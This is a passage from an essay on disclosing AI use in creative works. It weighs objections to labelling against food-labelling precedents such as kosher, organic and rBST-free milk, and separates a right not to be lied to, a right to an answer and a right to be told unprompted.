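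Another objection is that sellers don't tell buyers about other kinds of help. Celebrities publish memoirs that ghostwriters wrote, and famous painters have had assistants fill in much of the canvas. If those customers have no right to know, the objection goes, neither do buyers of AI-generated work. One answer is that a ghostwriter is still a person. A reader who wants human writing gets it, and a reader who wants to pay a writer has paid one, though perhaps not the one on the cover. But this answer doesn't help people who object to AI because the named artist didn't do the work. To be consistent, they should object to ghostwriters too, and they may be right to. The book trade has long tolerated that misleading practice, but this is a weak reason to accept undisclosed AI use as well.

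The appeals court's underlying worry was where required disclosure would end. Adler lists what people might ask about a single chicken breast, such as whether the bird lived in a cage and which political causes the company's executives fund. No label has room for all of this, and each required line may distract buyers from information they need more. The law could require only what a great many buyers ask for, but Adler replies that sellers will disclose those facts voluntarily because customers will reward them.

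The AI cases don't support Adler's argument. Surveys find very large majorities in favour of disclosure, yet Amazon still won't show readers what authors have declared about their use of AI. Consumer demand gets companies to disclose favourable facts much more reliably than unfavourable ones. Adler partly concedes this, since he doubts that any egg producer will volunteer how much cholesterol eggs contain.

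Makers can also object that their methods are their own business. A poet doesn't have to show readers her drafts, and a question about AI can force someone to discuss a disability. These are good reasons to keep the question narrow. A label that reads "The voice on this recording is AI-generated" reveals very little about the singer's life. Providing prompts, drafts and explanations would reveal far more, and a buyer rarely needs any of it. Creative freedom is a stronger objection to a notice inside the work than to a label on a store page, which leaves the artist free to make whatever she likes. The objection to a notice inside the work is particularly strong if uncertainty about who or what is speaking is part of the art.

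The last objection is that voluntary labels already serve people who care. Kosher food is the best example. Adler cites a 1993 article reporting that more than 6,000 firms produced it, although only about a tenth of Jews regularly followed the rules. Another example is organic dairy products, which can't come from cows treated with rBST. Kysar reports that their US sales grew more than fivefold between 1994 and 1999, though customers also had other reasons to buy them.

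These successful labels had advantages that "human-made" labels mostly lack. A kosher certifier can inspect a factory, but no one can supervise the years of work that go into a novel. Federal agencies defined "organic", so shoppers know what it means, whereas certificates for books differ in how much AI use they allow. Companies may also object to voluntary labels. The FDA suggested that sellers of milk from untreated cows add a sentence saying that it doesn't differ significantly from milk from treated cows, and Monsanto, which made the hormone, challenged some of those sellers' labels as misleading. The Vermont General Assembly later provided for a state-approved way to certify such claims. A publisher of AI-generated books could similarly complain that "human authored" implies its books are worse.

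Governments could define "human-made" and punish false uses of the term without making labels mandatory. Adler favours this kind of role for government. It would mostly help buyers who are content to choose from a short list of certified works, and would do little for those who want to avoid AI in uncertified works too.

### Three different rights

People who argue about a "right to know" often mean different things by it. The least demanding version is a right not to be lied to, which hardly anyone in the food dispute rejects, and Adler doesn't either. This right doesn't depend on whether the buyer's preference is sensible. A shop that sells a generated picture as hand-painted wrongs a customer who has silly reasons for caring about brushwork as much as one who has good reasons.

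A right to an answer when one asks goes further. Makers lose some privacy, but customers who don't care see no warning, so the objection about stigma is much weaker. Makers might also be free to decline openly, and buyers could draw conclusions from that. We expect roughly this of a market stallholder, who needn't volunteer that her jumpers were knitted by machine but shouldn't dodge the question if a customer asks.

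Nobody can question the makers of the thousands of games that Steam releases each month, so a right to ask is of little use online unless the store collects the answers and lets people search them. A filter does this well because it lets a buyer check every product at once and shows nothing to anybody else. The digital link on American food packages also informs only the people who look for the information, but they have to check each package separately. In the United States, a store could require makers to answer simply because its customers want to know, but a law that did so would still be compelled speech and would need a better justification than curiosity.

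A right to be told without asking is the hardest to defend, because it puts the information in front of everyone. There is a good case for it when silence would leave many buyers with a false belief that affects what they pay for, as with a commissioned portrait or a recording that seems to feature a real singer. The case is poor for a single generated texture in a large game, because most players lose nothing by not seeing a notice, provided the few who mind can find out before they buy.
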